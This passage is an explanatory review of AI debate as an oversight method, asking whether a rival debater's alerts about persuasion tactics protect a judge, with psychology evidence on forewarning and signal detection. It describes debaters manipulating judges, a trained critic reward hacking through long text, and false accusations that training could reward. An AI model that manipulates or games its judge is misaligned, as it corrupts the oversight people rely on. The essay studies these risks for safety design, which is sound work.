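# Does naming a persuasion tactic neutralize it? Forewarning, persuasion knowledge and alerts from a rival debater

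## Why AI debate depends on alerts from an opponent

An alert tells an audience that a speaker means to persuade them or is using a particular technique. Lawyers, for example, give alerts about opposing counsel. Psychologists have tested alerts in experiments since the 1960s, and have often found that people who receive one move less toward the speaker's position than people who do not. Less agreement doesn't always mean better judgment, because a warned listener may see through a bad argument or may simply trust everybody less, including speakers who are right.

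AI debate is a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. It is intended for questions that the judge could not settle alone. A debater that cannot win on the merits may try a tactic, meaning a feature of a message that can win agreement without giving better reasons, such as needless jargon or false authority. Much of the judge's protection then comes from the opposing debater, which has a reason to point out the tactic because it gains if the judge distrusts the other side, though this also gives the judge a reason to doubt the alert.

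### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favor whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. Developers train the systems on the verdicts, which makes the kinds of statement that win more common. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer alone.

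"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, but each came up because one debater stood to gain by mentioning what the other had left out.

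The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that lying in this debate game is harder than refuting a lie. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. If a simple, fast algorithm replaces the human judge, debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. The algorithm could settle far fewer problems alone. But they acknowledge that the judge in this theorem, though limited, never makes an error. Nobody can manipulate such a judge, so the theorem doesn't address persuasion tactics.

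Their one experiment shows the problem on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. The lies that still worked clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that this systematic weakness came from the rules, which let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore could not expose the lie by pointing to the dark patch where an 8 would have had a stroke.

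Researchers now train language models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play both parts on competition-style mathematics problems. As Alice, it wrote solutions, and as Bob, it critiqued them. A weaker model, which they did not train, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's was the rest.

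### Manipulation of the judge in the original proposals

Irving and colleagues recognized that a debater might try to manipulate the judge. They suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behavior once the other player has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. In the extreme case, where one debater, Alice, tries to take control of a human judge through text, they write that her opponent, Bob, "can win by pointing out the malicious attempt." They reason that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough for such an attack, so Bob gets a turn before Alice has finished. They do not explain why a judge already partly under Alice's influence would believe Bob. Elsewhere they are less confident about judges, noting that people suffer from belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A judge may also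 go on believing an emotionally convincing point of Bob's after Alice has shown that another of his points was misleading.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that the effect of pointing out a judge's bias depends on the judge. They treat pointing out such biases as an ordinary move in a debate. If the judge is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias, they argue, the debates could come out unbiased. If the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, debate could make it worse. Their intuition is that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses, so it works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They ask for experiments, including ones on whether judges with a racial or gender bias can set it aside when someone points it out.

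The same worry appears in later work. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They argue that judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but that systematic ones, for example from claims that play on biases or emotions, will not. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists systematic human error as a problem that needs solutions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that debate cannot do what its designers want if an honest debater cannot efficiently counter bad-faith arguments.

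### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that a rival neutralizes manipulation runs as follows.

1. The rival detects the tactic.
2. The rival gains by naming it, and does so.
3. The judge hears the alert in time and believes it.
4. The judge discounts by about the right amount, where discounting means giving a message less weight because of what one believes about its source or technique.
5. The discounting favors the sounder answer.

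The argument requires all five to hold. If each held in four out of five debates, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of debates. They also require quite different kinds of evidence.

Whether a debater can detect a tactic depends mostly on the AI's capability. Researchers can test this directly by planting a tactic in a message and seeing whether the debater finds it. Irving and colleagues want the debaters matched in strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its rival cannot refute. Using the same model for both roles solves this problem. They also consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they think would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But a tactic works on the judge, so the rival also has to know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal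 debate in which a lay judge picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding.

The evidence about the rival's incentive comes partly from the theory of the game and partly from how trained debaters behave. A zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to name Alice's tactics, but just as much reason to name tactics she never used, or to use some himself. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer until Bob won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. They fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but under such limits, any words a debater uses for an alert are unavailable for anything else. In the two-turn version of their game, Bob also speaks last, so nobody can warn the judge about him.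 Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters that have both become honest during training may forget how to point out lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again for a while.

Exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Psychology has most to offer on whether the judge believes the alert, because experimenters can vary when an alert comes and who gives it, and measure what the audience thinks afterwards. The results are hard to apply to AI debate because the alert in a typical psychology experiment comes from the experimenter, who, unlike a rival debater, has nothing to gain from it.

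Testing whether an alert makes a judge discount a tactic by the right amount requires three versions of the same debate: a clean one, one with the tactic, and one with both the tactic and an alert. Suppose the tactic raises a judge's confidence in a claim from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale. A perfect alert would bring it back to 50. An alert that leaves it at 58 has hardly worked, and one that lowers it to 35 has replaced a 10-point error with a 15-point error. Liu and colleagues built the first two versions, using debates about detective stories, and found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. They kept the other side's speeches unchanged from the clean version, so its rebuttals responded to a text without the tactics. Evaluating debate requires the third version, in which the rival can name the tactic.

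Testing the last premise requires questions with known answers and tactics on both sides, because a debater with the right answer can use jargon too. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics questions with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues gave the tactics to the debater accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the debater accusing an innocent suspect in others. Results are mixed on the broader question of whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains for people but no comparable gains for most AI judges.

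Verdicts in debate are training signals, so an alert could do good by discouraging tactics, even if it sometimes makes a correct answer lose. That is presumably why Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading behavior even if that leaves the question open. But alerts discourage tactics only if false alerts are rare or the judge rejects them. Suppose a tactic wins Alice 10 extra debates in 100 when nobody calls it out, while an alert that the judge believes loses her 20 in 100. If the judge believes an alert in 60% of the debates where Alice uses the tactic, and never in the others, then in 100 debates the tactic wins her 4 and loses her 12, so training will discourage it. Now suppose Bob also makes false accusations, and the judge believes an alert in half of the debates where Alice doesn't use the tactic. Avoiding the tactic then loses her 10 debates in 100, while using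 it loses her a net 8, so training favors the tactic.

### Four things an alert may say

What a judge can do with an alert depends on its content. In an invented example, a town asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, whether a footbridge can stay open through the winter. Alice will argue that it can and Bob that it cannot, and Bob goes first. Bob tells the judge that Alice is out to win the judge over and will rely on a clean inspection report from May. Alice then says that the bridge "exhibits nominal modal stiffness under ambient excitation" and that inspectors found no damage in May. Bob answers that the phrase about stiffness is jargon meant to sound expert, and that it means only that the bridge does not wobble much. Bob adds that the river flooded in June, so a report from May cannot show whether the flood washed out the foundations.

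Bob's opening remark is about Alice's intent to persuade. Such a remark can be informative in ordinary life, for example to someone reading an advertisement made to look like an article. But a judge in an AI debate learns almost nothing from it, because the judge knows the rules and the remark is equally true of Bob.

In his remark about the inspection report, Bob predicts what Alice will argue. This gives the judge time to think of objections before hearing her case, and the judge can check afterwards whether Bob was right. It also lets Bob introduce Alice's best evidence before she does.

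Bob names a technique when he complains about Alice's jargon. His complaint may be fair even if the bridge is safe, since people with sound conclusions also write badly. It gives a judge a reason to ignore one of Alice's sentences, but on its own it doesn't justify closing the bridge.

The point about the flood is strictly speaking a refutation rather than an alert, because it shows what is wrong with the argument's content instead of naming the technique the argument uses. Debaters often do both together. The judge can look up the date of the flood, which bears directly on the answer.

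Rivals would hardly need to name tactics if they could always refute the argument. Buhl and colleagues discuss obfuscated arguments, which a rival cannot refute because they contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation, even if both know it is there. An honest rival can tell the judge that such an argument is too tangled to trust, but a dishonest rival can say the same of a long, correct proof, and the judge may have no way to tell which situation they are in.

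### Three research traditions and one measure

Most of what psychologists know about alerts comes from three lines of research. The oldest concerns forewarning, an alert given before the persuasive message. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled these experiments in two meta-analyses (statistical syntheses of many studies). They found that warned people resisted the appeal when it arrived, but that on less involving topics the warning produced some agreement before then.

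Consumer researchers study persuasion knowledge, which is what a person believes about persuaders' motives and techniques and about how to respond to them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored this knowledge, and described how people develop it and use it to cope with advertisers and salespeople. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, report that the model has since influenced many other fields.

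Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, takes its name from vaccination. Inoculation prepares people to resist a later message by alerting them and showing them a weakened example of it along with a refutation.

Researchers often report such results as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average). Suppose people who hear a speech with no warning rate its claim at 56 out of 100 on average, people with a warning rate it at 50, and the standard deviation in both groups is 20. Then d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

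A debate judge gives a verdict rather than a rating, and the same d can change verdicts a lot or a little. If ratings follow a bell curve and people accept the claim whenever they rate it above 50, the warning in this example cuts acceptance from about 62% to 50%. If the average ratings had been 80 and 74, d would still be 0.3, but acceptance would fall only from about 93% to 88%. An alert with a modest effect can therefore change the outcome of a close debate without changing that of a lopsided one. Readers also cannot tell from d alone whether a warning improved discrimination (telling sound messages from unsound ones) or changed response bias (a general readiness to accept or reject messages), because doubting a true claim can produce the same 0.3 as doubting a false one.

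## What it would mean to neutralize a tactic

The claim that an alert neutralizes a tactic can mean three things. The alert may weaken the tactic, so that people who hear the alert move less toward the speaker than people who do not. It may remove the tactic's effect, leaving people where they would be if they had heard nothing. Or it may make people better at accepting sound messages and rejecting unsound ones. Each claim needs a different comparison, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

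### Weakening, removal and accuracy

To show that an alert weakens a message, an experimenter needs two groups who hear the message, one with the alert and one without. In the earlier example, people rated a claim at 56 without a warning and at 50 with one, an effect size d of 0.3. To show that the warning removed the message's effect, the experimenter also needs a group who heard no message. If that group rates the claim at 40, the message moved people 16 points and the warning undid only 6 of them. If they rate it at 50, the warning removed the whole effect, and if they rate it at 53, the warning left people 3 points lower than if they had heard no message. The effect size is 0.3 in all three cases because it compares only the two groups who heard the message.

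Research on corrections shows why it matters to include a group that never saw the message. In a typical experiment, people read about a warehouse fire and are told that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it. Some later read that this was false, some get no correction, and others never read about the liquids. A correction usually makes people rely less on the false cause, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. The false cause can keep influencing people who remember the correction, and even people who were warned about this beforehand, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*. These corrections refute a specific claim, which gives people more information than naming a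 technique does.

When a debate speech also contains good reasons, however, the fairer baseline is what the judge would have believed after hearing the same debate without the tactic. It would be wrong to use her view before the debate, because a judge who returns all the way to that view has discarded the good reasons along with the tactic.

Completely removing a tactic's effect doesn't guarantee better judgment, because the tactic may have been pushing people toward the truth. Testing accuracy requires both sound and unsound messages, and a way to score people's judgments of both together.

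### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides such a score. Let H be the share of sound messages that a judge accepts and F the share of unsound ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

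d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The theory assumes that every message gives the judge some impression of how sound it is, and that the judge accepts the message if the impression is strong enough. Sound messages make a stronger impression on average than unsound ones. The measure of discrimination is d' (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is zero for a judge who cannot tell sound messages from unsound ones. The measure of response bias is c, the distance from the neutral point midway between the averages to the judge's threshold for acceptance. It is negative if the judge leans toward accepting messages and positive if the judge leans toward rejecting them.

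d' compares a judge's responses to two kinds of message, while the effect size d compares the averages of two groups. Researchers can also report a change in discrimination as a d, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) do in *Re-examining the bad news game* for studies of a game that teaches players manipulation techniques. Researchers dispute whether such training improves discrimination, but in one of the experiments the paper lists, players became more reluctant to believe headlines in general (d = 0.47) while their discrimination hardly changed (d = 0.09).

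Suppose a judge accepts 80% of sound messages and 50% of unsound ones. Then d' = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. After an alert, the judge accepts 66% of the sound messages and 33% of the unsound ones, so d' = 0.41 − (−0.44) = 0.85. Acceptance has fallen by 17 points for unsound messages but also by 14 points for sound ones, and the judge discriminates no better than before. In a study that used only unsound messages, the alert would look like a clear success. The alert instead raised c from −0.42 to 0.01, which made a credulous judge neutral. If the judge had still accepted 80% of the sound messages but only 33% of the unsound ones, d' would have risen to 1.28.

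The same shift in c can raise or lower the number of correct judgments, depending on what share of the messages are sound. With equal numbers of sound and unsound messages, this judge's accuracy rises from 65% to 66.5%. If nine messages in ten are sound, accuracy falls from 77% to 66%, and if only one in ten is sound, it rises from 53% to 67%. Seabrooke and colleagues similarly argue that because most people come across more true news stories than false ones, an intervention that makes them doubt true news is likely to do net harm.

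Stanislaw and Todorov cite a courtroom example of instructions that change only the threshold. The work they cite found that how judges defined reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

AI systems can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants 196 false notices, such as requests for payment, each paired with a legitimate one. The assistants rated each notice's credibility and then decided whether to act on it with simulated tools. Without a warning about misinformation, Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out 29% of the harmful actions and 89% of the legitimate ones. With the warning, it carried out 7% and 48%. These figures give a d' of 1.78 without the warning and 1.43 with it, while c rises from −0.34 to 0.76. The sample is too small to establish that discrimination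 fell, but there is no sign that it rose. The warning did help the model's credibility ratings separate false notices from legitimate ones, but its actions showed no matching improvement.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is independent of response bias only if impressions of sound and unsound messages both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Otherwise, a change in the judge's threshold alone can change d'. Many researchers therefore prefer to collect graded ratings and calculate how often a judge rates a randomly chosen sound message above a randomly chosen unsound one. A judge who is guessing scores 50%, and a perfect judge scores 100%.

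### Choosing between two debaters

A debate judge has to choose between two sides rather than accept or reject each speech separately. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a forced choice involves no threshold, because the judge picks whichever side makes the stronger impression. If the judge starts with no preference between the sides, the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d' of 0.84 gives 72% correct. The alert in the worked example moved c but barely changed d', so it would barely change this figure.

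Suppose a judge scores Alice's case at 70 and Bob's at 60. If an alert makes the judge take 15 points off both, Alice still wins, 55 to 45. If the judge takes 15 points off Alice alone, Bob wins 60 to 55, whoever is right. General warnings about persuasive debaters may therefore do very little to improve or worsen verdicts. To change a verdict, an alert must apply more to one side than to the other, and a rival has reason to give alerts of this kind.

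The detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues ran show what one-sided suspicion can look like. The judges received no alert, but after the verdict each said which side had seemed more biased. Those who correctly named the side with the tactic had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Yet they identified the culprit about as often, 52% of the time against 51%. This is to be expected when tactics are as common on the right side as on the wrong one, because turning against the side that uses one is then as likely to lead a judge away from the truth as toward it. The comparison isn't a clean test of noticing, because some judges may have called a side biased only after deciding against it.

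The judges were also not good at noticing tactics. About 55% reported bias in debates that contained a tactic, compared with 49% in debates that contained none, a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.17. Many of them would presumably have found a false accusation plausible.

### When the debater with the right answer uses a tactic

Someone can use a persuasion tactic and still be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a human adviser argued for the correct answer with mistaken reasoning, and the participant came to accept it. A rival who exposed the mistaken reasoning would have been telling the truth, but might have led the participant away from the right answer.

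This example shows when discounting does harm. A judge with a d' of 0.84 gets 72% of clean debates right. If one debater uses a tactic that makes their case seem half a standard deviation stronger than it is, a judge who is alerted might subtract exactly that half, or overreact and subtract a whole standard deviation. The table gives the share of correct verdicts. In its last two columns, the debater using the tactic has the right answer in 50% and 40% of debates, respectively.

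| Judge's response | User is right | User is wrong | User is right in half | User is right in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 83% | 60% | 71% | 69% |
| Exact discount | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Double discount | 60% | 83% | 71% | 74% |

When the debater with the right answer uses the tactic, any discount lowers the judge's accuracy, even one that exactly cancels the tactic's effect, because the tactic was pushing the judge toward the right answer. If right and wrong debaters use the tactic equally often, an exact discount is still the best policy, but it improves accuracy by only about one point over doing nothing. If the debaters who use the tactic are right more than about 55% of the time, an exact discount does worse than doing nothing.

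In the last column, the overreaction does best. If users of the tactic are usually wrong, its appearance is evidence against them, which is a reason to do more than cancel its effect. Let q be the share of users who are right. In this model, the best judge cancels the tactic's effect and then subtracts a further ln[(1 − q)/q] / d' standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. For q = 0.4 this extra discount is 0.48, so the double discount is nearly ideal. It is zero at q = 0.5 and negative above that, where the judge should add some back in favor of the tactic's user.

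It is hard to know q. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found appeals to authority in about 65% of 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The fact-checkers had rated most of these claims false or misleading, so we can learn little from the figure about how often true claims appeal to authority. If they do so just as often, the appeal is no evidence of falsehood.

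Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge treats a tactic as proof of error. They asked AI models to rate claims about recent events from 1 to 7 for believability. On topics where Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no facts to go on, it rated true claims 0.88 points above false ones. A briefing on common persuasion strategies cut that gap to 0.44, because its ratings of true claims fell and its ratings of false ones did not. When the briefing included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false, the gap was 1.96.

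GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder. In a parallel experiment, 749 people rated true claims at about 5.1 on average whichever briefing they had, so the briefings did not make them more cynical, even without the reminder. The full briefing raised their chance of ranking a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, but it did not significantly widen the average gap between their ratings of true and false claims, which was the main measure. Some judges may therefore confuse tactics with falsehood, but not all do.

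### The tactic, the passage or the speaker

A judge who believes an alert still has to decide how much to ignore. In the footbridge example, a judge who ignores only Alice's jargon still learns that the bridge doesn't wobble much and can give that fact the weight it deserves. A judge who ignores the whole passage loses that fact, and one who ignores Alice altogether also loses the inspection report from May, even though its wording was fine.

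When a debater uses jargon, the ideal judge ignores the jargon and considers the rest of the passage. With some other tactics, ignoring the tactic means ignoring nearly the whole passage. If Alice's only support for a claim outside jet engineering is that a famous jet engineer agrees with her, little is left once the judge disregards the endorsement.

Discounting the speaker makes sense when the tactic reveals something about her honesty and the rest of her case depends on her word. If Alice invents an engineer, the judge should doubt her account of a private talk with the inspectors, but can still read the May report and weigh any argument that can be checked without trusting her.

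People can learn which speakers to discount, but apparently not from the conversation alone. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%. Debate judges usually don't get that feedback either.

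## Warnings that a speaker intends to persuade

An experimenter can warn people about a speaker without knowing whether the speaker is right. The experimenter may tell them only that someone will try to persuade them, or may also give the topic and the speaker's position. Most experiments on such warnings used students, who then heard or read a short argument against something they believed. The results depend on when the researchers measured the students' attitudes and how much the topic mattered to them.

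### Why a warning might change attitudes

The most common explanation is that people prepare counterarguments. A student who learns that a speaker is about to call for higher tuition fees can think of objections before hearing the speech. Wood and Quinn describe this thinking as careful but biased, because people look for support for their own view and for faults in the speaker's. If this explanation is right, warnings should have the most effect on topics people care about and little effect on people too distracted to think.

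Another explanation is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. People who hear that a message is meant to change their minds may reject it to reassert their right to disagree, without thinking about the topic. Fukada (1986) provides some direct evidence, finding that people warned of persuasive intent were more concerned that someone was manipulating their opinions. Reactance theory predicts that warnings about a speaker's intent will cause more resistance than warnings that give only the topic and position.

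A warning may also make the speaker less credible. Briñol, Cárdaba and colleagues (2015), in *La advertencia del intento persuasivo en contextos publicitarios*, review evidence that people believe a speaker less once they see the speaker wants to convince them. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes contesting the content of a message from contesting its source or its persuasive strategy. Looking for counterarguments might help people tell good arguments from bad ones, since they will presumably find stronger objections to the bad ones. Reactance and lost credibility, however, would count against a sound argument as much as an unsound one.

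Warnings can also produce agreement. McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that a warning makes people worry that they may be gullible. They can avoid this worry by moving toward the speaker's position in advance, so that the speech appears to have had no effect on them. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people move toward the middle of the scale, whatever the speaker's position, because a moderate view is easy to defend and makes them look open-minded.

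### Petty and Cacioppo's experiments

Some of the best-known evidence that people prepare counterarguments comes from two 1977 experiments by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They gave people a written warning of the topic and position of a coming message, on an issue that affected the participants personally. When participants then listed their thoughts, they tended to write down objections to the message and support for their own views.

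Wood and Quinn later calculated effect sizes for these experiments, and in both the message backfired. In the first, the 80 people who received the warning ended up further from the message's position than 40 people who had received neither warning nor message (d = −0.74, where negative means away from the speaker). The second experiment compared 30 people with 15 and gave almost the same result, −0.75. But the warned participants had also written down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and the comparison group had not, so the figures combine the effect of the warning with that of thinking about the topic.

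Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 experiment gives a cleaner test of the warning, because everyone received the message. Some students first learned that it was intended to persuade them. The message concerned a change in university policy. For some students the change would come soon enough to affect them, and for others it was years away. Overall, the 57 students with the warning agreed with the message less than the 59 without it (d = −0.50). Nearly all of the difference came from students whom the change would affect (d = −1.32). Among the others, the difference was small enough to be chance (d = −0.17). According to Briñol and colleagues, the warned students resisted the message more because they argued against it more intensely.

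The effect of −1.32 is very large, but it comes from 41 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.99 to −0.64. The experiment also doesn't rule out reactance. Both groups received the same threat to their freedom, but people may react more strongly to it when the topic is important to them.

### Attitudes before the message

Wood and Quinn pooled two sets of studies separately. One set measured attitudes between the warning and the message, and the other measured them after the message. All the warnings in their main analyses were about messages that opposed the audience's existing views.

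People who had been warned moved toward the speaker's position before they received the message (d = 0.37, 20 studies). This fits McGuire and Millman's explanation fairly well. The shift was large when the warning described the speaker as an expert (0.71) and absent when it described a peer (−0.04, though from only three studies), as one would expect if people give in early to a speaker they don't think they can resist. Studies with expert speakers also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive, so Wood and Quinn could not fully separate the two effects. After experimenters said the message had been cancelled, warned and unwarned people no longer differed significantly (0.08, seven studies), which suggests the warning had not given people a lasting reason to change their minds.

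The evidence supports Cialdini's explanation less well. If people were just moving to the middle, they would only need to know the topic, but warnings that gave the topic without the position had little effect (0.11, three studies). The shift was also no larger when people expected to state their opinions publicly. The exception was in two experiments, where participants who expected a discussion with an opponent about something of little importance to them shifted a lot (0.87), so a wish to appear reasonable probably does matter in that setting.

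Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, recommend that people who design warnings, for example against fraud, point out the threat to the listener's opinion without implying that the listener is gullible, since people who fear looking foolish may agree before hearing the message. This early agreement did not last until the end of the message, however, and a debate judge gives a verdict only after hearing the speeches.

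### Attitudes after the message

After hearing the message, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did (d = −0.38, 95% CI −0.48 to −0.28, 17 studies). If attitudes follow a bell curve and half of unwarned listeners side with the speaker, about 35% of warned listeners would.

In 1998, William Benoit had found a similar effect across 12 studies, with a mean correlation of r = .18 between receiving a warning and resisting the message. With groups of equal size, that equals a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The two estimates aren't independent, because Wood and Quinn expanded Benoit's set of studies. Benoit found about the same resistance under all the conditions he examined, while Wood and Quinn found that it depended heavily on whether people had the motivation and opportunity to think. The table shows the averages from both analyses, with the number of studies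 in parentheses.

| Studies | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the listener | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Topic with few or distant consequences | 0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People list their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| A task distracts people after the warning | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (3) |

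The two rows on consequences come from experiments that compared high and low involvement directly. Warnings had a strong effect on people with something at stake and, on average, none on people without. Two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992) probably exaggerate this contrast, with effects of −2.31 and −2.70 in groups of only 10 and 20 people. Without them, the average for involving topics would be about −0.6, still far from the average for uninvolving ones. Warnings on less involving topics are not always useless, though, since seven other studies that used only such topics had an average effect of −0.23.

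People distracted by an unrelated task after the warning still moved toward the speaker's position before hearing the message, so this early agreement apparently takes little thought. But the same kind of distraction eliminated the resistance that warnings usually produce after the message. The 0.20 in the table is not significantly different from zero, and three more studies that combined distraction with a delay averaged 0.05. This is good evidence that the resistance requires thinking, although it comes from few experiments.

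People may also forget the warning. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, which applies this research to scams, hypothesizes that people who process a message superficially don't remember the warning and so don't argue back. The experiment analyzed 162 people's responses to an advertisement for a fictional bottled water brand.

Extra time between a warning and the message does not help everyone resist persuasion. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* states that forewarning works better with a longer delay because people can use the time to generate counterarguments. Wood and Quinn found that waiting 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations in the three experiments that varied the delay directly, all of which used topics that mattered to the participants. Across the full set of studies, a delay made no reliable difference, presumably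 because people with no interest in a topic don't spend the time thinking about it.

The results for different kinds of warning count against reactance. Resistance after the message was about the same whether people learned only of the speaker's intent (−0.45), only of the topic and position (−0.42), or of all three (−0.39). Before the message, warnings that mentioned intent even produced more agreement than warnings that did not. Wood and Quinn do not reject reactance entirely, because few of the experiments measured people's motives or clearly set out to provoke it. The speaker's expertise had a large effect before the message but made no significant difference afterwards.

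### How much of the message's effect remains

Wood and Quinn used seven studies that included a group given neither warning nor message to test whether warnings remove a message's effect or only weaken it. People who received both were closer to the speaker's position than people who received neither (d = 0.21, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.37), so on average the message shifted people's views despite the warning.

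That interval comes from a fixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect in these seven studies. A random-effects model treats them as a sample from a wider range of possible experiments and allows the true effect to vary among them. It gives an average of 0.23, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.61. The studies differed far more than chance would explain, so the wider interval is the better guide to what would happen elsewhere. It includes zero, so complete removal remains possible as an average result. But it also includes effects larger than most of those that warnings produce, so it is not evidence that removal usually happens.

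The two averages come from different sets of studies, so adding them together is not a reliable way to estimate how much of a message's effect a warning removes. Warned people were 0.21 above those who heard nothing and 0.38 below those who heard the message without a warning. Adding these would give the message alone an effect of 0.59, of which the warning removed nearly two-thirds. A few experiments had all three groups, which allows a rough calculation within each experiment.

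In Fukada's experiment, warned people were 0.85 above the group without a message and 0.54 below the unwarned group. The message alone therefore had an effect of about 1.39, and the warning removed about 40% of it. The warning removed about a third of the effect in an experiment by Hass and Grady (1975) and 70% in one by Romero and colleagues (1996). In Hollander's 1974 study about joining the Peace Corps, a topic of little relevance to the first-year students who took part, warned people were more persuaded than unwarned people. In the two experiments that Dean and colleagues published in 1971, warned people ended up further from the message's position than people who had heard no message, as they did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiments with thought listing. The average of 0.21 therefore includes results ranging from a warning that increased persuasion to one that made the message backfire.

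### Newer experiments and AI speakers

Most of this research is old. Wood and Quinn analyzed attitudes after the message using studies published between 1961 and 1996, which had an average of 95 participants. The later studies tended to find more resistance, for unclear reasons. Recent experiments have tested warnings about advertisements and about conversations with AI systems, which, unlike a prepared speech, can respond to objections.

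In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot that was working for a campaign. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). Participants who knew the purpose also argued back more and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale. They did not leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. This looks more like counterargument than a refusal to listen, and the paper describes the response as more cognitive than emotional. But these participants also found the chatbot colder and thought less of the campaign behind it. Disclosing only that the speaker was an AI did not lower opinions of the campaign.

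*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect. Participants gave their opinion on a topic, and some then read a general warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI system that tried to change their minds. In the second study, another group also learned the system's specific motives. The researchers measured both opinions on the topic and general trust in AI before and after the conversation, which makes it possible to check whether a warning about one conversation also affects trust in AI generally.

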